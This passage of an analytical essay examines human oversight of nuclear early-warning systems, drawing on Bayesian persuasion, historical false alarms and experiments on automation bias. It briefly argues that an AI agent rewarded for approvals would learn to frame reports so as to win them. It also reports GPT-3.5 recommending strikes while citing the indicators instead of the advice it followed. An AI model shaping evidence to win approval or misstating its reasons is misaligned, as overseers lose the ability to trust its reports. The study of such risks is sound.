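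Hill's theory is conceptual and he offers no measurements, but he usefully distinguishes losing qualifications from shortening a document. A long report can bury the main doubts that a one-page summary could preserve. The president's briefing can be very short and still include the sentence "only the satellites have seen this".

Major General Ty Neuman, then in charge of strategic plans at Air Force Global Strike Command, gave a different reason for involving a human. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports him saying that AI is only as good as the data fed into it and that nobody could tell from the output whether the data had been corrupted, so a human must be in the loop. He is right about the danger, but a human who sees only that output could not detect the corruption either.

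### A truthful report that wins too many approvals

A report can mislead even when it contains no false statements and the person deciding knows exactly how it was produced. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor must report the findings honestly but can choose how to investigate, including which witnesses to call, which tests to run, and what to ask an expert.

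The same numbers work for proposals. Suppose a proposal is good with probability 0.3, and the approver will say yes only if the chance that it is good is at least 0.5. With no further information the approver refuses everything. Now a reporter, who wants approval whatever the truth, designs a test that labels every good proposal "good" and also labels bad ones "good" with probability 3/7. Out of 1,000 proposals, 300 are good and all of them get the label. Of the 700 bad ones, 300 get it too. The probability that a proposal labelled "good" really is good is

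0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5,

which is just enough, taking the authors' convention that an undecided approver says yes. The approver approves 600 proposals, and half of those approvals are wrong.

The approver gains nothing from this arrangement. Refusing everything would have been right in 700 cases, because 700 of the proposals were bad. Following the labels is also right in 700 cases, with 300 sound approvals and 400 sound refusals. A fully informative test would have led to no mistakes, but the reporter would have won only 300 approvals, half as many as with these labels.

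This approver's review is worth no more than refusing everything, even though it scores fairly well on the previous section's measure. The detection rate is 400 out of 700, or 57%, and the false-refusal rate is zero, so *d* − *f* is 0.57. But the reporter keeps all the benefit of the information it supplies. An overseer can therefore have a respectable detection rate and still add nothing when somebody else controls the evidence and knows how much doubt the overseer will tolerate.

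An approver can reduce wrong approvals by demanding stronger evidence. If the prior probability that a proposal is good is μ and the approver requires a higher probability *t*, a reporter who designs the test to win the most approvals gets them in a share μ/*t* of cases, and a share 1 − *t* of those approvals are wrong. With μ at 0.3, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts approvals from 60% to 33% of cases, and the share of them that are wrong from half to a tenth. This protection depends on the approver knowing how the test works. Someone who assumed that a "good" label meant a good proposal would approve all 600 proposals labelled "good", whatever standard they thought they were applying.

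The central assumption fails because the people who design missile warning systems do not normally want a launch. Their greatest fear is missing an attack, and that fear can produce the same lopsided reports without anyone trying to persuade the president. If a system never misses an attack, its silence is trustworthy but its alarms are doubtful, just as the label "bad" in the example is always right and the label "good" is right only half the time. But the prosecutor mislabels only as many cases as the judge will tolerate, while designers who report anything above a 1% chance go far beyond that. A president who knew the threshold was 1% would never launch on the alarm alone. The danger is that a president hears "attack warning" without knowing how low the threshold was.

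The assumption is more realistic when someone benefits from approval. An adviser who already favours a strike might choose which intelligence questions to ask with that aim, and every answer could still be true. The assumption would also be more realistic for an AI agent trained on how often people approve its plans, because the training would favour whatever style of report wins approval, even if nobody intended that.

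### Would better fusion mean fewer false alarms?

American commanders want more software in this chain, mostly for speed. In its 2025 statement to Congress, which Mishra and Reiner quote, STRATCOM repeated its 2022 human-in-the-loop pledge and added a plan to "enable and accelerate" human decisions. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said in November 2024 that he would like to be able to offer options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours if a president asked for something new. He ruled out letting a machine decide. His example applies best to slower crises, where a president has time to request new plans. Still, producing options that quickly would leave very little time for the legal review that prepared options get.

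A current project shows how much of the framing might pass to software. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, was seeking bids for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". It would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar, location data and classified intelligence reports, according to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026). It should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The software would issue alerts with confidence scores, for use by an analyst in the loop, by a human on the loop or in an automated process. It would also send data straight to other machines that direct military operations.

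The project concerns threats in space and missile defence, where a typical decision is when and where to fire a scarce interceptor. Although it is not a system for launching nuclear weapons, Agahi treats it as a sign of what the military might add to early warning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors* describes an earlier request from the same office for low-cost sensors that can track hypersonic and ballistic missiles and tell decoys from real threats. The office hoped to demonstrate them in orbit within two years.

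In a January 2025 debate covered by Breaking Defense, former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued that faster classification would give the president more time to decide what to do. But processing is only part of the delay. Ground radars cannot confirm a track until the missile comes into view, however fast the software is. Larger savings would have to come from the time officers spend comparing reports, which is also when they might notice a mistake. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop worried that faster analysis would lead everyone to decide faster. Others pointed out that a change of doctrine could also create time.

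The better argument for fusion is accuracy. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Agahi adds that software could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles and recognise odd readings from a failing sensor. These gains are plausible, particularly because technical failures caused several past false alarms. Information from a new source could also correct an error that a tired officer looking at one feed would have passed on.

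The warning system in the previous section's example detected 99% of attacks and gave a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If better fusion made false alarms ten times rarer, there would be one about every 270 years, which would be a large improvement in safety. But by a rough calculation, with a one-in-a-million chance of attack on an ordinary day, an alarm would still be false about 91% of the time, compared with 99% before. The president would therefore have almost as much reason to doubt each alarm.

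It would also be hard to know whether the improvement was real. Paul Scharre, who led a Pentagon group on autonomous weapons policy and opposed Mineiro in the debate, asked what data anyone could use to train a system for nuclear war. He also claimed that AI cannot adapt to new situations, which is too sweeping for current models. Engineers can learn what a missile looks like from many test flights and space launches, but they lack examples of a nuclear attack, or of the confusion of a crisis just before one. Nobody can watch a system for 270 years to count its false alarms, so engineers would have to estimate the rate from simulations, which contain only the kinds of error that somebody thought to include.

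## When warning systems were wrong, what stopped the error?

Nuclear warning systems have raised several serious false alarms, and declassified American records show in some detail how people recognised them. In the American cases, duty officers caught the error before anyone asked the president for a decision. Those officers could see some of the sensor data, which a president listening to a briefing could not.

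### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

Four command posts jointly assessed missile warnings: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (SAC, the predecessor of STRATCOM), the Pentagon's command centre and a backup centre in Maryland. They conferred at three levels. A missile display conference let duty officers compare data, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the president. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, counted 3,703 routine display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms reached the second level in that time, and none had ever reached the third.

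One of the four came on 3 October 1979. Odom's White House memo *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) records that one of three radars on the West Coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

Five weeks later, on 9 November, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack that included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The data came from a test scenario that had got into the live warning system, which automatically passed it on to other command centres. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter, in a report enclosed with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that the picture was inconsistent. Their direct feeds from the warning satellites and radars, which were working normally, showed no missiles.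 A threat assessment conference judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's formal assessment.

By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had left without him. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, but *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) says that missile and bomber crews did.

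The officers found out that the attack was false much sooner than anyone found out why it had appeared. Within twelve days of the alarm, Brown told Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

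The false alarms of June 1980 were caused by the failure of a 46-cent circuit in the equipment that prepared NORAD's messages to other command posts. NORAD constantly sent these messages to check its lines. They had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When the circuit failed, some of the zeros became 2s at random.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and soon afterwards 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, where the screens showed nothing because they received their data by another route. In less than two minutes, SAC had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Six minutes after the first report, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's display showed 200, and then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already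 landed. Brown described this sequence to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

Air Force personnel gave the Senate investigators three reasons for concluding within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The disagreement between posts was partly luck, because if the circuit had sent every post the same plausible figures, only the sensors would have contradicted them.

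The incident still took 32 minutes to close. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the episode and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But under that conference's checklist, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had already confirmed that there was no threat.

Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings came back. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six, and the bomber crews started their engines again. The software had been changed after the first alarm, but the change failed to catch the second. NORAD quickly said it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC stood down after 17 minutes.

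*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, attributed the false alarms to procedural errors and poor software checks. Until June 1980, NORAD had no screen that showed what it was sending to the other posts. Afterwards it added one, stopped using blank attack warnings to test its lines, and checked outgoing messages against the data that had gone into them. It also built a separate test facility for $16 million. SAC had required its duty officer to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. Its new instructions required the officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds first.

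One account suggests that an alarm came closer to the president than the conference levels imply. In his memoirs, the former CIA director Robert Gates wrote that Odom woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) places this in November 1979, but researchers have since questioned that date, and the hour would fit 3 June 1980 better. If Gates's account is right, one official with a telephone had bypassed the formal procedure, and Carter was spared a false report because, again, other sensors had detected no launches.

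People who studied these events disagreed about how dangerous they were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, because the people in the system had corrected the machines. GAO told Congress in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argued that the same faults could have had worse results during a political crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. These judgements are compatible, because the officers had good evidence that the alarms were false, but it was only by chance that the faults occurred on quiet days.

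### What did Petrov do?

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the control centre south of Moscow that had to validate such warnings. His screen rated the alert's reliability "highest", but he decided that the alarm was false. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors at an unusual angle.

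Accounts differ on what Petrov told his superiors. BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), based on an interview with him, says near the beginning that he decided not to report the launches, but later says that he telephoned army headquarters to report a malfunction. Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action", but also that the warnings may have gone automatically to the General Staff, which seems to have called him for more information. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) states as fact that the alerts went there automatically. If so, Petrov could not have kept the alarm secret, and his contribution was to tell people who had already received it that he did not believe it.

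Petrov had weaker evidence than the Americans had in 1979 and 1980. The BBC and Russia Matters both mention that radar operators had seen no missiles. But satellites could give the Soviet Union about 30 minutes' warning and radars at most 15, so ground radars could not have detected an attack for roughly the first 15 minutes. A 2001 reprint of the article, Forden, Podvig and Postol's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, adds that he decided in less than five minutes. He could have learned very little from the lack of radar sightings by then.

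He also doubted the alert because he had learned to expect a massive American first strike, and thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. He knew the satellite system had flaws, and found it suspicious that the alert had passed all of its 28 or 29 checks so easily. These reasons were sensible, but they would also have led him to dismiss a real attack with five missiles. He later put the odds that the alert was real at 50-50 and said he had never been sure. Researchers have since designed experiments based on his situation.

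Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war single-handedly. At least three more command posts stood between his centre and the Soviet leadership, and Soviet forces were organised mainly to retaliate after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. Even if he had confirmed the alarm, the most likely result would have been a preliminary order to prepare the forces. But he did not know what his superiors would do, and he correctly told them that the computer's alarm was false.

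### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Russian officers at the Olenegorsk radar station detected a rocket rising from the direction of Norway (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *The Norwegian Rocket Incident*, 2022). It looked to the radar crews like an American submarine-launched missile, but Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights.

This alarm went further up the chain of command than the others. According to a history page from EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, Russia put its nuclear forces on alert and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the suitcase used to authorise a launch. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* quotes Yeltsin as saying soon afterwards that he had used the suitcase for the first time and had contacted his defence minister at once. It is much less certain that he considered retaliating. Seth Baum,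 a risk researcher whom Russia Matters also quotes, writes only that Yeltsin "allegedly" did.

The radar had correctly detected a rocket. A second kind of sensor would have confirmed the detection and made the alarm look more credible. The useful evidence was a notice the scientists had sent to neighbouring countries before the launch, but the launch still surprised the Russian leadership. The rocket's continued flight north towards Svalbard resolved the alarm, and the tension lasted only a few minutes.

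Yeltsin's case is the only one of the four in which a head of state is known to have taken part before the alarm was resolved. It therefore provides the only direct evidence about the person who holds launch authority, but that evidence is limited. Yeltsin did not order a launch, but the public record does not show whether he doubted the warning, followed his advisers' doubts or had enough time to see the rocket go elsewhere.

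### How much does a second sensor add?

Bayes' rule shows how much these other sources of evidence were worth. In terms of odds, it says

odds of attack after the evidence = odds before × *P*(evidence | attack) / *P*(evidence | no attack).

Suppose the chance of an attack on a given occasion is one in a million, and a sensor detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on one occasion in 1,000. These numbers are invented, and the sensor is less reliable than the warning system in the earlier examples. Over a million such occasions, we would expect about 1,000 false alarms and one real one. An alarm therefore makes an attack about 990 times as likely as it was before, but the chance is still only about 0.1%.

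If a second sensor also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the odds rise by another factor of 990. They are then 980,100 to 1,000,000, or a 49.5% chance of attack. But if whatever set off the first alarm was bound to set off the second, the second alarm adds no evidence and the chance remains 0.1%.

The table gives results for an ordinary day and for a crisis in which the prior chance of attack has risen to one in a thousand. In the third row, the second sensor gives a false alarm 1% of the time when the first does.

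| Evidence | Chance of attack, ordinary day | Chance of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.1% | 49.8% |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 49.5% | 99.9% |
| Two alarms, partly shared errors | 8.9% | 99.0% |
| Two alarms, same cause | 0.1% | 49.8% |
| One alarm, second independent sensor silent | 0.001% | 1.0% |

The last row is closest to what happened in 1979 and 1980. When a sensor that would detect 99% of attacks detects nothing, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of about 100, which is why officers could be confident so quickly. The calculation also supports Sagan's point about crises, because the same two readings that leave a one in 100,000 chance of attack on an ordinary day leave a one in 100 chance during a crisis, which a commander might find very hard to dismiss.

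A sensor that detects nothing is good evidence against an attack only if it would have detected one by then. If a radar had a 10% chance of detecting the missiles that early, detecting nothing reduces the odds of an attack by only about a tenth. Petrov was in roughly this position, or a worse one. If the radars had still detected nothing ten minutes later, that would have been strong evidence, so a short deadline can make a second sensor useless even when it works perfectly.

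A merged display may not show whether two alarms are independent or share a cause. On an ordinary day, an attack is about 500 times more likely if they are independent. If the software also hides that a third sensor has raised no alarm, operators lose the kind of evidence that ended the American false alarms.

In June 1980 SAC's officers could compare two displays, one fed directly by the sensors and one by NORAD. A single merged display built from NORAD's output would have shown missiles. But the two sources were not fully separate. Only the satellites and one type of radar sent their data directly to all four command posts. The radars that watched for Soviet land-based missiles sent theirs only to NORAD, so the other posts received those results through the equipment that had failed.

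### When operators did not stop the error

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, human operators of the Patriot, an American air-defence system, failed to stop a similar kind of error. The system detects and classifies targets and can fire at them automatically. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, did not register. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so its crew lacked the wider picture of air traffic that might have led them to correct the label. They had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack and fired. The British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had delayed,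 the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

On 2 April a battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. In *Army of None*, former Pentagon official Paul Scharre writes that a commander ordered the launchers made ready but did not intend to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, and the interceptors hit a US Navy F/A-18. On this account, the battery would not have fired without the commander's order, but nobody had approved the shot.

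A task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board later found that Patriot operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units, so even a very rare classification error was likely to occur at least once. Because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, crews should have doubted alarms more than they had learned to.

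The Tornado's crew died because the Patriot battery's operators had little time and no second source, and thought that waiting might kill them. They could protect themselves only by firing. SAC had a similar fear in 1980, since bombers on the ground would not survive an attack, but its precaution was reversible. It could start the engines, keep checking, and switch them off again.

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a September CNN story based on four anonymous sources, describes a more recent case. An analyst used a chatbot that misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and a report that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The military came close to boarding the ship before the mistake emerged.

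It is unclear how the error came to light, which is what matters most for judging human oversight. Somebody may have checked the chatbot's answer against the original documents, or fresh intelligence about the ship may have contradicted it. It is also unclear whether a required review caught the error or a sceptical individual happened to ask, and whether those planning the operation knew that a chatbot had been involved. It does seem clear that the analyst did not catch the error and that the claim then reached other people as an intelligence report. Everyone who received it was relying on the same mistake, much like command posts reading one faulty message. The case is still firmer evidence about AI than the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, where AI's role is disputed.

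### Only the caught alarms are on record

All four of these nuclear alarms ended without a launch, but that is weak evidence that people reliably catch false alarms. Even if the four were a fair sample, a system that missed half of all such alarms would still catch four in a row about 6% of the time. They are also not a fair sample, because a large launch on a false alarm would probably have started a nuclear war and left few people able to study it. Anyone who can study the history will therefore find that people caught the worst false alarms, whether the chance of catching them was 99% or 60%.

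Secrecy also affects which cases are known. The public did not learn about a third alarm until 2012. On 28 May 1980, SAC's display had shown 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Accounts of the Soviet and Russian cases rely largely on interviews and press statements, and other nuclear states have released far less information.

The Patriot cases have the opposite bias. Shooting down an ally leads to an inquiry, while an operator who correctly ignores a bad label may leave no record. Four nuclear successes and two Patriot failures therefore don't show that nuclear officers are better at catching errors than Patriot crews. The reasons people gave for their decisions are better evidence than these counts. In 1979 and 1980, officers rejected the alarms because particular sensors contradicted them, and they would presumably have reacted differently if those sensors had shown missiles. Their review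 was therefore a real check on the warning system. The Patriot crews had much less to check with.

The record contains even less evidence about false refusals, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ever came under nuclear attack, and so their officers never had to decide whether to believe a true warning. A duty officer who dismissed every alarm without checking it would have the same perfect record as the officers who checked. Brown told Carter in June 1980 that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one to be ignored, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that began amid stray data.

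## How do people treat a machine's warning when time is short?

In 1979 and 1980, American officers had sensors that contradicted the false warnings, and they believed the sensors. Four historical alarms cannot show how often people would do the same, or what they would do if they had come to trust the machine and the contrary evidence was harder to interpret. Experiments can vary people's trust in the machine and the clarity of the evidence, but only with volunteers and invented crises.

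Most of the experiments look for automation bias. This bias can lead to errors of commission, such as accepting a false report of missiles despite evidence against it, or errors of omission, such as doing nothing because software has classified a real missile's heat as a fire.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), an experiment with a simulated flight task that predates modern AI. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. They did worse at monitoring than participants without it, because they missed events that it did not flag. Some also followed its recommendations when these contradicted their training and other, fully accurate instruments.

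The opposite error is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to think it more reliable than one's own judgement. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. Horowitz (2026) uses the example of a missile-detection algorithm trained on too little data to show how much harm overconfidence could do, but he also describes "trust gaps", in which people's trust in a technology lags behind its improvement.

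### An AI recommends a first strike

A survey experiment for an undergraduate thesis put 113 people in a situation modelled on Petrov's. They faced five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to look at 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack, and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

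One group saw only the indicators. Two other groups also saw a risk assessment, supposedly from a language model trained on military data, although the experimenter controlled what it said. In the four practice crises, one of these two groups saw only reasonable assessments, while the other saw the AI make one obvious mistake, rating a low-risk crisis as very dangerous.

In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI estimated a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Among people who had seen only a reliable AI, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those with no AI and 9.1% of those who had seen the AI fail.

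These percentages imply that about 11 of 35 people launched in the first group, 3 of 34 in the second and 4 of 44 in the third. The AI's advice more than tripled the launch rate, but the difference was only about eight launches. A rough 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 5 to 41 percentage points, so advice from a trusted AI probably made people more likely to launch, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. More than two-thirds of the people who trusted the AI still refused its recommendation.

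Some of the increase may have been reasonable. Suppose people began by thinking the AI was equally likely to be a good system, right 95% of the time, or a poor one, right 60% of the time. After four correct assessments, the chance that it was a good system would be about 86%. If one of the four had been wrong, it would be about 33%. A sensible person would therefore give more weight to the AI that had not failed.

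But the AI used only the 25 indicators that participants could also see, although it might have analysed them better. Participants had about four seconds per indicator, so relying on a summary was tempting. People without an AI had the same indicators and the same 105 seconds, and about 91% of them decided not to strike.

Seeing the AI fail once brought the launch rate back to about the level of the group that had no AI. This is encouraging, because a training exercise could easily include a failure. However, the fifth crisis tested only a wrong recommendation. The people who had seen the failure may have learned to compare the AI's advice with the indicators, or they may have stopped trusting it. Learning to compare would raise the detection rate with little change in the false-refusal rate, while distrust would raise both. Finding out which happened would take another test in which the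 AI's warning was right.

The experiment also had no group with a human adviser, so some of the deference may have been to expert advice in general. About 68% of participants reported no significant relevant expertise. Their task also differed from Petrov's. He had to judge whether missiles were already in flight and could only report his view to others, while they decided whether to start a nuclear war.

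The thesis repeated the experiment with two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, running each ten times per condition. With no AI advice, neither launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from the apparently reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation cited the danger in the indicators and did not mention the advice. These models are old, so the launch rates are weak evidence about current systems. The explanations suggest a risk in using a second model to check the first, because the second could repeat the first model's conclusion and present it as its own reading of the evidence.

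### Soldiers, civilians and aircraft

A much larger pair of studies used a simpler task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only urban adults. Respondents had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy.

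Participants did five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most of the timed rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, but the advice was right about half of the time under both descriptions.

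Horowitz and Kahn found roughly what they had expected, that a little knowledge of AI is worse than none. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little more relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. Reliance also depended on the task's difficulty, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be. But only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly. The most experienced group must therefore have been mainly people who used AI or had heard a lot about it, so the result provides little evidence about engineers who know how a particular system fails.

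In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The table covers practice and the easier timed rounds, in which a careful person could see enough to check the AI's answer.

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
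| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to a correct AI answer, as a share of rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row is the better measure of automation bias. The figures in the second row are about half as large because they include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could be misled. On either measure, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make an error by following the AI.

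It is harder to say why the cadets did better. Members of the public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, so many had no reliable judgement of their own to defend. But the cadets' advantage remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and trust in it, none of which predicted the errors. Military training may account for the difference, but people who enter West Point differ from other students before any training begins. The cadets also took the test three years later, when more people had used AI tools. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause.

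Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups showed far more algorithm aversion than automation bias, because the last row of the table is much larger than the second. That conclusion looks doubtful, because the count of aversion seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If 702 people each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in four-ninths of them, there would be about 1,560 rounds with advice, which is close to the study's total of 1,592 for the public. Somebody who was right, heard that the AI agreed and kept the same answer would then count as averse. They also caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer. The similar figures for the two groups are therefore weak evidence that cadets were as reluctant as civilians to take good advice.

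In the younger public sample, respondents switched answers in 12.1% of cases after AI advice and 11.1% after human advice. Among cadets, the figures were 6.5% and 6.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so people in this task seem to have deferred to advice in general, not specifically to machines.

The cadets paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser was said to have been tested. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the survey described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the younger public sample hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be a good habit with real equipment, but in this survey the description did not indicate whether the advice was right. An officer who relies on a system's certification could be misled in the same way if the testing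 did not cover the situation they faced.

### Twelve minutes as president

Identifying aircraft in a survey is very different from deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, used a virtual-reality simulation called *The Nuclear Biscuit* that more closely resembled a launch decision. Between September and December 2021, they collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. They ran one experiment and two controlled observations.

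In *15 minutes to save the world*, *Guardian* reporter Borger (2021) describes trying the simulation. A siren sounded in the Oval Office, and an officer led him to an underground situation room. A voice told him that sensors had detected 299 missiles leaving Russia and that officials had high confidence they were heading for the United States, probably for its missile silos. About 2 million Americans would die. His national security adviser was stuck in traffic. A general warned that he would lose all the land-based missiles if he did not decide within the 12 minutes and 44 seconds left on the clock.

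An aide then gave Borger three strike options. The smallest would kill 5 to 15 million Russians, the next 10 to 25 million and the largest 30 to 45 million. Borger asked whether a cyberattack could have caused the warning and learned that nobody could be sure. He rejected all three and ordered a strike only if missiles landed and confirmed the attack.

Kütt told Borger that the great majority of participants so far had chosen one of the three options and that very few had decided not to respond. *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's later summary of an interview with Weiner, says that two-thirds chose to launch, even when warned about uncertainty or a possible false alarm. These accounts are hard to reconcile. Kütt was speaking while the project was still under way, and he may have been counting different people or different responses. Weiner and Kütt deposited transcripts of the simulations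 and follow-up interviews (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025), which should let other researchers examine the choices more closely.

Participants in this simulation might have launched because they trusted the sensors, because they thought a president must retaliate, or because the general told them they would lose the missiles if they waited, so a decision to launch doesn't by itself establish automation bias. Weiner told Borger that people wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway, and that some seemed to choose an option just to get it over with. A person who does that may doubt the warning without acting on the doubt.

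The options also affected the choice. When Weiner explicitly listed not launching as an option in a later, separate survey experiment, more people declined to launch (*In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, Scientific American). Some of them would apparently have chosen the strike with the fewest casualties if the list had contained only strikes. They always had the right to refuse, but many seem not to have thought of it. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente write in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* that without an explicit "no launch" option, most people choose some form of retaliation, even if they are deeply uneasy about it.

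Adding a worse option can make people more likely to choose a nuclear strike. Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and colleagues asked Americans about a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike would save 20,000 US troops. People choosing between no strike and one that killed 100,000 civilians were more likely to choose that strike if they were also offered one that killed two million. Scientific American reports that people who had declined to strike when given two choices often switched to the "better bomb" when a worse one was available. Shops use this "decoy effect" to sell products, and *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) raises the concern that the same biases that affect shoppers may also affect leaders in a nuclear crisis. A planner who added a very large strike to the president's book for completeness could therefore make a smaller one more likely.

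### Is it the clock, the adviser or the lack of expertise?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of time pressure. Everyone in the Petrov-style experiment had 105 seconds per crisis, so the experiment shows how AI advice affects people under a deadline, but not whether they would have deferred less with an hour. In the aircraft studies, the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft, and people may defer more because they see less. The virtual-reality simulation combined a clock with a siren, a persuasive general and a short list of options. The survey about Iran did not involve incoming missiles, yet the list of options changed people's answers, so more time alone would probably not remove that effect.

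In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) cite psychological research in which tight deadlines and heavy mental load make people rely on quick, automatic judgements. They add that an AI warning system saves time only if people do not spend that time checking the result. If the software detects an attack two minutes sooner but verifying its answer takes three minutes longer, the president has a minute less than before. This is a good argument, but it applies less to a system whose results are quick to verify.

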